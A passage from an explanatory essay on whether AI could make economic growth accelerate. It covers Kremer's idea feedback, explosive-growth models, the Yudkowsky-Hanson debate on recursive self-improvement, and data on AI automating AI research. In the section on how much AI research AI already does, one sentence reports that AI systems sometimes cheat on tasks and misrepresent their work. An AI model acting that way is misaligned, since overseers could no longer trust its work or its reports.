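Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, c × A^(φ − 1) × L^λ. If population rises in proportion to A, because better methods feed more people, the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). Growth then speeds up if φ + λ is above 1, stays steady if it equals 1, and slows if it is below 1. The table shows how long each doubling of A takes if growth starts at 0.1% a year and φ is 0.4.

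| Doubling of A | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 744 years | 693 years | 567 years |
| Second | 854 years | 693 years | 374 years |
| Third | 981 years | 693 years | 247 years |
| Fourth | 1,127 years | 693 years | 163 years |

The last column uses Kremer's rough estimates of φ and λ. With those values, A would become infinite after about 1,670 years, so the equation can describe growth only until something else limits it.

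If the population instead grows at a steady rate n regardless of output, and φ is below 1, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/(1 − φ). At that rate, the boost from a growing population exactly offsets the drag from a growing stock of ideas. With Kremer's values and population growth of 1% a year, ideas grow by 1.2 × 1% ÷ 0.6, or 2% a year. If population growth halves, so does the growth rate of ideas. If the population stops growing, people still have new ideas, but the growth rate of ideas falls towards zero. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches a similar result in a newer model. In that model, saving more or doing more research mainly raises the level of output, while long-run growth depends on population growth.

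According to Coefficient Giving, rich countries stopped meeting the conditions for accelerating growth around 1880. Birth rates fell even as incomes rose, so extra output made people richer without increasing the population. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate since about 1900.

### Population and past growth

Kremer's theory implies that population grows faster as it gets larger, and over very long periods it did. World population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. In his data, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. The pattern ended only in recent decades, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes.

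But the theory fits much of the farming era poorly. By Kremer's own figures, population grew from 7 million in 4000 BC to 100 million in 500 BC, or 0.076% a year. Over the next 2,000 years it grew to 425 million, or 0.072% a year. Growth was no faster in the later period, even though there were many more people. Epidemics and invasions explain part of this, but the figures look more like Hanson's steady farming mode than a continuous acceleration.

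Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another around the end of the last ice age. He assumed they began with similar technology and with populations proportional to their land area.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
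| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 |

By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and farms, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. If initial population made no difference to technology, the chance of the five regions ranking in this order would be only 1 in 120.

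Five cases are weak evidence, and larger regions may have had other advantages. Coefficient Giving points out that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia. The simple model also gets the size of the differences wrong. When Kremer fitted it to the density of the largest region, it implied 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate.

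Another difficulty is that industry began in Britain, even though China and India had very large populations. Kremer answers that people may invent more when they are richer, and that countries use each other's inventions, so the theory applies to the world as a whole. That is reasonable, but it leaves few ways to test the theory after regions came into contact.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whose work Coefficient Giving discusses, doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before the industrial revolution. He proposes that growth rose once, slowly, between 1500 and 1900. Kremer himself found some signs of a break around 1800 and thought people might have become more inventive then. Population growth probably helped speed up invention over the very long run, but it does not explain why growth jumped when it did.

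### Machine workers in place of people

With capable enough AI, people could spend economic output on computers that run machine workers, which could produce both more output and more ideas. Tom Davidson made the first full case for this in his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy.

| Period | What extra output brings | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
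| Before about 1880 | More people, who have more ideas | Speeds up |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people, but not more of them | Roughly steady |
| With AI that can replace workers | More machine workers, who have more ideas | Speeds up again |

Davidson estimated a more than 10% chance that world output would grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, a rate at which it would double in under three years. He combined a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one-third that such growth then follows. Elsewhere in the report, he put the overall chance at about 30%.

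A rival explanation for the end of the acceleration is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. If so, more machine researchers might not restore the acceleration. In several growth models Davidson examined, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas as hard to find as they were. In the same models, falling birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been easier to find. This supports his explanation only if the models describe earlier growth correctly.

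### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assessed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. Their main argument in favour is a version of the ideas feedback. They write output as A × K^β, where K stands for everything that investment can increase, including machine workers. β (beta) is the combined weight of all these inputs. In the notation used above, growth accelerates when

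λ/(1 − φ) + β > 1

The first term is the long-run growth in productivity that comes from each 1% of growth in research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from American estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so β must be above 0.68. If doubling the number of factories, computers and machine workers doubled output, β would be 1. β would be too low only if land, energy and other inputs that investment cannot increase had a combined weight of 0.32 or more.

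The condition also applies to the farming era, with people in place of machine workers and land as the fixed factor. Bouscasse and his co-authors estimate land's weight in England at 0.54 before 1760 and 0.29 in 1860. If research was as hard then as Bloom's figure of 0.32 implies, the feedback was too weak to speed up growth before 1760 and barely strong enough in 1860. Kremer's values of φ and λ give 2 instead, which is more than enough in both periods. Kremer counts everyone as a possible inventor, whereas Bloom measures research effort, which has grown much faster than the population.

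Nobody knows which figure suits the farming era better. If the lower one does, something other than population growth must have started the English acceleration. An AI economy could still have a strong enough feedback loop, because its fixed inputs might matter much less than land did in England.

Erdil and Besiroglu's next argument does not depend on new ideas. Even with unchanging technology, output could grow by 30% a year if machine workers were cheap enough. They estimate that this requires a cost per worker of no more than

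$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. By a middle estimate of the human brain's computing power, a machine worker would have cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so investing 20% of output would be enough. If the brain's computing power were ten times as great, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, fast enough to make up that difference in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots, however, and assumes that AI software can be as efficient as the brain.

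Their last argument is that rapid automation could cause a very large one-time increase in output. A hundredfold increase over 17 years would mean average growth of about 31% a year, even if growth then returned to normal. The increase would be smaller if important tasks were hard to automate.

Four of the counterarguments carry the most weight:

- Governments might restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last, because the gains from AI would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but smugglers got both out.
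- Land, energy or the time needed to build equipment might limit output. Towns and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and people use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth from the Sun, so these limits may be distant.
- Automation might take so long that even a very large gain would mean modest growth each year.
- AI systems might be too unreliable for companies to use without human supervision.

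Erdil and Besiroglu think each of these is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They still conclude that such growth this century is only about as likely as not, even if AI can do nearly all work, because nobody has tested the models in such conditions. That conclusion is fair, but they dismiss the limits of land and energy too quickly. The speed of building power stations matters within a few years, long before the amount of sunlight reaching the Earth limits growth.

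Davidson has since concentrated on cases where AI takes over research before it takes over most other work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, makes growth explode within six years. The model is simple and assumes that recent trends in AI progress continue. In September 2026, Davidson argued that a shortage of data would slow such an explosion but not prevent it (Forethought, *Tom Davidson*).

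### Hanson's three reasons

Hanson's argument for fast growth relies less on ideas. In IEEE Spectrum, he gave three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth:

- Factories could make a machine worker in much less time than it takes to raise and educate a child. He thought this could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
- Computing has long become cheaper much faster than the economy has grown. If most workers were computers, the cost of adding workers would fall just as quickly.
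- People improve a technology faster when more of them use and study it, so a larger computer industry would improve computers faster.

Only the last of these is a feedback between output and ideas. An earlier model by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows how much cheap computing could do without any such feedback. Labour has a weight of 0.25, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. While people do most of the work,

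growth = (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once machines can replace people, labour's weight passes to computers:

growth = (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

In the model, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If computers stopped getting cheaper, growth with machine workers would be only 4.3% a year (1 ÷ 0.23). The acceleration therefore depends on computer prices continuing to fall, which the model assumes but does not explain.

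### The knife-edge objection

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that explosive growth follows too easily from how Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu set up their models. In the simplest model of this type, output is proportional to capital, so capital's exponent is exactly 1. Growth eventually fades if the exponent is slightly lower, and output becomes infinite in a finite time if it is slightly higher. Economists call a result that depends on one exact value a knife-edge.

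This objection is weaker than it looks, because Erdil and Besiroglu's condition holds for any β above 0.68. Steady growth, by contrast, usually requires an exact value. In the first table above, the doubling time stays constant only if λ is exactly 0.6, and growth accelerates for every higher value. Davidson makes the same reply and adds that a model in which output becomes infinite can still be useful until physical limits take effect.

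Hammond makes a stronger case that the forecasts are sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. In a version of Hanson's model where technology improves with experience, reducing labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the long-run doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth was no longer possible. Nobody can measure labour's weight that precisely. Models like this can show that growth might speed up, but they are a poor guide to how fast it would become.

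Hammond also expects the figure of 0.32 to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. That would remove most of the ideas feedback, though growth from cheap machine workers could continue. He adds that rapid improvement in one industry does not necessarily speed up the whole economy. If pizza became very cheap, people would soon have enough of it and want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza might not help them make hamburgers.

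The economist Pietro Peretto formalises a related idea in a growth model that Coefficient Giving discusses. As an economy grows, new firms appear and spread research over more products, which keeps growth steady without requiring any parameter to take an exact value. Davidson objects that the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, whereas a few large firms dominate many markets. Hammond forecasts that AI will speed up growth considerably for a while, but he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

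### Copies and children

AI would restore the same loop because output would again pay for more workers, who would produce more output and ideas. World population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, but copying a trained model onto an existing computer takes hours rather than a generation. The number of machine workers can therefore grow as fast as companies can build and power computers, or faster if software improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens more efficient AI software to population growth among automated researchers.

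The machine version of the loop also has no obvious counterpart to falling birth rates. People chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, but a company has reason to keep adding machine workers as long as they bring in more money than they cost.

However, copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, which would make them less inventive than the same number of people. If this duplication halved λ, the figure of 0.32 would fall to 0.16, and β would have to exceed 0.84 for growth to accelerate.

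Consumption is another difference. In the farming era, additional people ate most of the additional output. Machine workers need electricity and replacement parts but no food, housing or leisure, so their owners could reinvest the rest, which would speed up the loop. In Hanson's model, competition drives the wages of machine workers down as fast as computer prices fall, possibly below what a person needs to live on. People can still become richer, but only if they own enough of the capital.

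Growth also depends on demand for what the machines produce. When the human population doubles, output can double by supplying the same food and housing to twice as many people. When only the number of machine workers doubles, each person has to consume more or better goods for output to double. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could make explosive growth much harder if AI did not also speed up research, but they reply that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

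## Improving the improver: whether any past transition did it

Copying a machine worker adds researchers without making any of them better at research. AI could also make the researchers better if AI systems designed their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If nothing like this happened in earlier accelerations of growth, their speed is a poor guide to what AI could do.

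### Yudkowsky's two levels

Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He treats evolution and human thought as two kinds of optimisation, meaning a search through possible designs for the rare ones that work. In both, he distinguishes the designs from the process that searches for them.

Natural selection produced better animals, but they did not usually improve the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection itself. People then improved their tools and sciences while their brains hardly changed. Yudkowsky allows for rare exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which added a step to the cycle by combining the genes of two parents, and science, which taught people to think more effectively. He wrote that after such changes "everything proceeds faster from there".

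An AI that could redesign itself would remove the separation, because each improvement would also improve the search for the next one. Yudkowsky therefore objected to extending a graph of past growth into the future. He preferred to compare the amount of searching with the quality of the designs it produces. Even if that relationship never changed, an AI that kept getting better at searching would move along it much faster than people have.

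He also disliked forecasting a doubling time of one month without knowing what the next great invention would be. He thought one month could be far too slow for a self-improving AI but would be far too fast for a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, for which he found seven years more believable.

Each improvement might take vastly more effort than the last. Yudkowsky answered this objection by arguing that natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant force and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. Human evolution is only one case, and much simpler brains may have had many easy improvements available. Yudkowsky also wrote that such analogies are useful for qualitative predictions at best.

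### Hanson's test against history

Hanson replied in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* that this theory should make predictions about the past. He read it as predicting that the largest jumps in growth came from new processes of improvement, such as natural selection or human culture. Changes such as sex, writing and science, which modified an existing process, should have caused smaller jumps, and ordinary inventions should have mattered least.

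The historical record fits this ranking badly. In Hanson's estimates, the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar proportions, although only the arrival of humans brought a new process of improvement. Writing is a poor candidate for the cause of farming, because it did little for farmers. Hanson allowed that the two roughly coincided, but writing came thousands of years after farming, which makes it an even weaker candidate than he said.

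As for industry, he pointed out that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful. He guessed that networks of specialists made the difference, and that these could form only in a large, dense economy.

Hanson added that being able to change oneself does not mean knowing how to do it well. Someone who could rewire their own brain would still have to know which connections to change.

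Yudkowsky answered that farming had not occurred to him when he was thinking about major innovations. In retrospect, he thought it mattered because it supported about a hundred times as many people, which put more minds to work even if poor nutrition made each of them slightly less effective. Surplus food later supported specialists and cities, where people invented writing.

This answer is a large concession, because it attributes the agricultural acceleration to more searchers, as in Kremer's theory, with no change in how they searched. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the process of improvement to speed up growth if past changes had no connection with past speedups.

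### Output and the speed of search

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *Observing Optimization*, arguing that output is a poor measure of how fast a search is progressing. If a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy, and the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves replace the old ones but the land supports fewer wolves. The wolf population falls even though evolution has found a better design. Human history has similar cases, such as better weapons, which may reduce the population if they change it at all. Yudkowsky would rather measure how quickly new designs replace old ones.

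He also explained why the process of improvement so rarely changes. A change that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations dies out unless it also helps its carriers within about two generations. Societies neglect such changes too, because the benefits are uncertain, come late and are shared by everyone.

Yudkowsky denied that only these rare changes matter, since an ordinary invention can have a huge effect by making many others possible. He claimed that if history shows progress with almost no self-improvement, progress with self-improvement should be far faster.

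Hanson replied that nobody could have much confidence in a theory with no useful connection to the historical record unless other data supported it. Yudkowsky said that predicting a doubling time requires a close fit to data, but judging whether AI progress will be smooth requires much less. By the end, Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that changes in the process of improvement may be larger than other innovations on average, but he thought that several other features of an innovation were also important.

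Hanson has the stronger argument about the past. Yudkowsky is right that a search can speed up without raising output, but then past output cannot support his theory either. His point is also a problem for anyone who expects self-improving AI to start a new growth mode, because growth modes are defined by output.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues model this difficulty in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They separate the abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broader abilities that raise economic output. The first group can improve at an accelerating pace while the second does not, for example because there is plenty of feedback on code but little useful data on other kinds of work.

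### Self-improvement before AI

Some technologies before AI also helped to improve themselves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if recursive self-improvement means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the term could cover almost any technology in human history.

Mokyr's loop between science and its instruments is one example, and machine tools, which shape the metal parts of other machines, are another. A lathe needs an accurate screw to guide its cutting tool. Around 1800, the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut unusually accurate screws, which could then go into better lathes. But an engineer still had to decide what to change in each new lathe, and his thinking did not speed up in proportion to the lathes' accuracy.

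Schooling acts on the people who make improvements. Well-taught pupils can become better teachers and write better textbooks. But the process is slow, because each round takes about twenty years and every child has to start from the beginning.

The professional engineer is probably the best example from the industrial revolution. Walker Hanlon's *The Rise of the Engineer* (2022) uses British patent records to show that engineers emerged in that period as a distinct group of inventors, who patented more than others did and in a wider range of technologies. There had always been inventors, but now some people trained for the work and made a living from it. The rise of engineers fits the timing of the faster productivity growth of the nineteenth century better than that of the first growth around 1600.

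Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the number of American researchers grew 100-fold over seven decades. Yet income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, so the increase in organised research seems to have sustained growth without speeding it up.

Computers are the closest precedent for AI, because engineers design new chips with software that runs on older chips. Hanson used the example of Doug Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, who expected that a team using computer tools to improve its own tools would see a burst of productivity. Engelbart was right that the tools could do this, and he foresaw what later ones would look like, but his team did not pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought marketing, competing standards and other practical matters had more influence on who gained from computers.

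Crawford's view that growth has always improved the mechanisms of growth fits all these cases. In Freethink, he counts a new type of machine tool as a small improvement and electric power as a large one, and treats only stone tools, farming and engines as fundamental enough to define an era. On this view, a self-improving AI would continue a very old pattern. But the view does not help much with forecasting, because it covers both the lathe and the steam engine and gives no way to tell in advance which will matter more.

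Crawford also describes a new kind of improvement. A company could test a change on a large group of identical machine workers, measure the results and keep whatever worked. Once training had corrected a mistake, none of them would make it again. Companies can't do this with human employees, who differ from one another and eventually leave.

The historical examples therefore differ from self-improving AI mainly in degree. Better tools helped people make even better tools, but people still did most of the inventing. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may be different because it could contribute much more to producing the next generation of AI.

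### Software in the place of people

Chan and colleagues describe progress in AI software with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software.
- E is the research effort that goes into improving it.
- λ measures how much faster progress becomes with more research effort.
- β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. (Erdil and Besiroglu use the same letter for something else.)

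Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many machine researchers, so E is proportional to A. Writing E as k × A gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of A increases as A rises if λ is greater than β. This is the condition for accelerating growth in the general ideas equation, φ + λ > 1, with 1 − β in place of φ. Better software lets the same computers run more machine researchers, much as better methods once fed more people.

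The software in this model does the same work more efficiently but need not become more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result a "labour explosion". He suggests this is something of a lower bound on what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

The condition may also explain why earlier technologies did not take off by themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 as the ratio of λ to β for the American economy. At that value, a loop that runs only through ideas slows down even if machines do all the research. If the same ratio applied to lathes, even lathes that designed their own successors would not have set off an explosion. For this loop to work, AI software must therefore be an unusually productive field of research.

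It may be. Averaged over three fields of AI research, the estimates that Chan and colleagues use are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a ratio of 1.39. They then work out what would happen after full automation:

- Each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31.
- Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
- At the recent pace, the first doubling takes about 4.5 months.
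- Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast.

At that point, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

The same equation can describe partial automation. Suppose research effort is A^s × H^(1−s), where H is a fixed amount of human effort and s is the weight of AI in research. Growth then accelerates only if s is greater than β ÷ λ. With the values above, AI needs a weight of at least 72%. A tool with a weight of 10% or 20% would speed up its own improvement a little, but progress would not keep accelerating.

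The table applies these calculations to estimates from several fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists the figures for chess, vision and language. The last two columns assume full automation, a β of 1.01 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| Field | λ ÷ β | Weight AI needs in research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
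|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Not possible | 13% longer | Never |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 79% | 17% shorter | 24 months |
| Average of three AI fields | 1.39 | 72% | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 53% | 46% shorter | 9 months |

These estimates are very uncertain. Of the three fields in the average, only one has a 90% interval that lies entirely above one. The estimates measure research effort crudely, by counting the people who published papers. They also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains counted as software progress may have come from larger computers. But most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio.

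A λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord and *Efficiency vs Capability* both assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and the ratio were still 1.39, progress would become ten times as fast in about 23 months. The ratio therefore matters much more to the forecast than λ.

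### Whether today's loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that gaining a point requires roughly 15% more efficient software, and that achieving that efficiency gain has taken roughly 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore keep accelerating only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

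So far, the gain seems to be smaller than the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4%.

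This result is compatible with the 17-month estimate, which covers the period after AI takes over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain from each point to be rising, so a loop that falls short now might soon stop falling short.

*Efficiency vs Capability* adds that AI must both take on more of the tasks that make up AI research and do each of them with less computing power. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still do limit progress. If it only takes on more tasks, a fixed number of computers has to cover all of them, and the machine workforce does not grow.

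For progress to accelerate, the returns to research must exceed one on both measures. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. *Efficiency vs Capability* acknowledges that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency improvement produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

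### Experiments, computing power and time

Machine researchers still have to test their ideas, and testing uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and experiments used the rest.

Chan and colleagues report that the answer depends on how large those experiments must be. If they have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. More efficient software would not solve the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion, and developers would use the freed computing power to train larger models. If researchers can reliably predict from small experiments what will work in large models, computing power is much less of an obstacle. They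 can already make some predictions from very small models, but nobody knows how far this approach can go.

Good algorithms may also need large computers before they are of much use. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs and relatively small ones in little runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

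AI capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 200 adds nothing until T grows too. The simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability* leave out both of these limits, so they show only whether machine researchers could replace human ones.

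The studies thus disagree more about which inputs belong in the feedback equation than about the equation itself. The case for an explosion from software alone is weakest on experiments, because the outcome depends on a relationship that nobody has measured well. If an AI boom also led to more spending on computers, the limit on experiments would ease, but only as fast as people could build the computers.

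In the simplest equation, software improves continuously, and its quality can become infinite by a definite date. In practice, researchers have to train and test one system before it can help build the next. Ord shows that quality can still become infinite by a definite date only if the length of these rounds falls towards zero quickly enough.

He describes an early model in which the speed of computers first doubles after two years. The faster machine researchers then need only one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, which is about how long the largest training runs can last today, speed would never become infinite, but computers would still be 16 times as fast after 3.75 years and would become 16 times as fast again every year after that.

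### How much AI research AI already does

Developers report that AI now does a substantial part of their work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also measured automation across all its work on developing models. It divided the work into 378 types of task, weighted them by the staff time they take and rated how far AI had automated each one. The share that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

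The 26% is not directly comparable with the 72% weight in the feedback equation, because a weight measures how much faster research would go with better AI, and a task may take up a lot of staff time without holding up progress. If companies spend efficiently, each input's share of research spending would be a better guide to its weight, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what developers spend on running AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not give the share itself.

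Another measure is the length of the research tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Chan and colleagues report that this length has grown from seconds in 2023 to hours or days. On a common test of software and research tasks, the length at which models succeed half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continued, AI could complete projects that take a human expert several months by mid-2028, though someone would still need to check the work of a model that succeeds only half the time.

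Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at deciding what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

AI does much better at some kinds of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in developers' own tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

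The evidence on whether AI can produce original research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI's ideas were rated highly against human ones, and another that found weaknesses in AI's research judgement and execution. They also caution that test questions differ from the real problems of training a model. An AI that writes code and runs experiments makes human researchers faster, but if people must still invent the methods, they limit the pace of progress, as engineers did with machine tools. Showing that this has changed would require AI systems to keep finding better training methods that were not in their training data.

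## Tasks that stay slow: why automation may not raise growth much

Slow human tasks can limit a whole economy just as they limit AI research. This is the main reason economists give for expecting AI to resemble earlier automation rather than start a new growth mode. For example, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

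Kremer, who also built the population model, published a theory of weak links in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that it was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), arguing that the remaining human tasks might keep growth moderate, but that growth could still explode if AI completely took over the production of both goods and ideas.

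### Unlimited free software

Suppose the economy produces its output from many tasks. Then

output ÷ today's output = (sum of s × x^((σ − 1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ − 1))

- s is a task's share of spending today.
- x is the multiple by which the amount of that task grows.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

When σ is below one, the exponent on x is negative, so the term for a task shrinks towards zero as the task becomes plentiful. The terms for all the other tasks stay where they were. If tasks with a combined share s become free and unlimited, the formula reduces to

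output ÷ today's output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output to 1 ÷ 0.98 times its present level, a gain of about 2%. The share rule does not apply here because it holds only for small improvements.

| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of spending | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
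|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, based on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because the capital-labour estimates also include firms replacing labour by giving machines new tasks.

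Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

The 19% gain from unlimited cognitive work is too low, however, because it assumes that the people who used to do this work don't take other jobs. Suppose they all move to the remaining human tasks and become as productive there as the people already doing them. Cognitive work earns about half of all wages, so the labour available for the other tasks doubles, and the gain rises to 48%. If investors then doubled the stock of other machines and buildings, output would be 2.4 times its present level, but these gains would still happen only once.

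### Automation in the United States since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also measured how much automation has contributed to American growth. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

Suppose a worker who earns $20 an hour sorts 100 parcels an hour, and a machine that costs $40 an hour sorts 150, so the worker is cheaper per parcel. Once engineers improve the machine to sort 200 parcels an hour, the two cost the same per parcel. The firm can then switch to the machine, but switching saves nothing. The gain comes later, when the machine sorts 400 parcels an hour and a worker would still sort only 100.

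Productivity growth in the model therefore has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the figures are

1.2% a year ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machines thus improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. The official data measure education's contribution separately, so the slightly negative baseline does not mean that education was useless.

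To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

The two economists then calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on another task, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Spending on the automated tasks would have shrunk as they became cheaper, so further improvements in them would have hardly mattered. If machines had stopped taking on new tasks in 1987 instead, that would have eliminated 20% of productivity growth in the computer industry and 57% in car manufacturing.

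The figures above come from the draft of 29 March, and earlier estimates differed. In a February 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced that month gave a gap of at least 5 percentage points, though it compared machines with human and other improvements combined.

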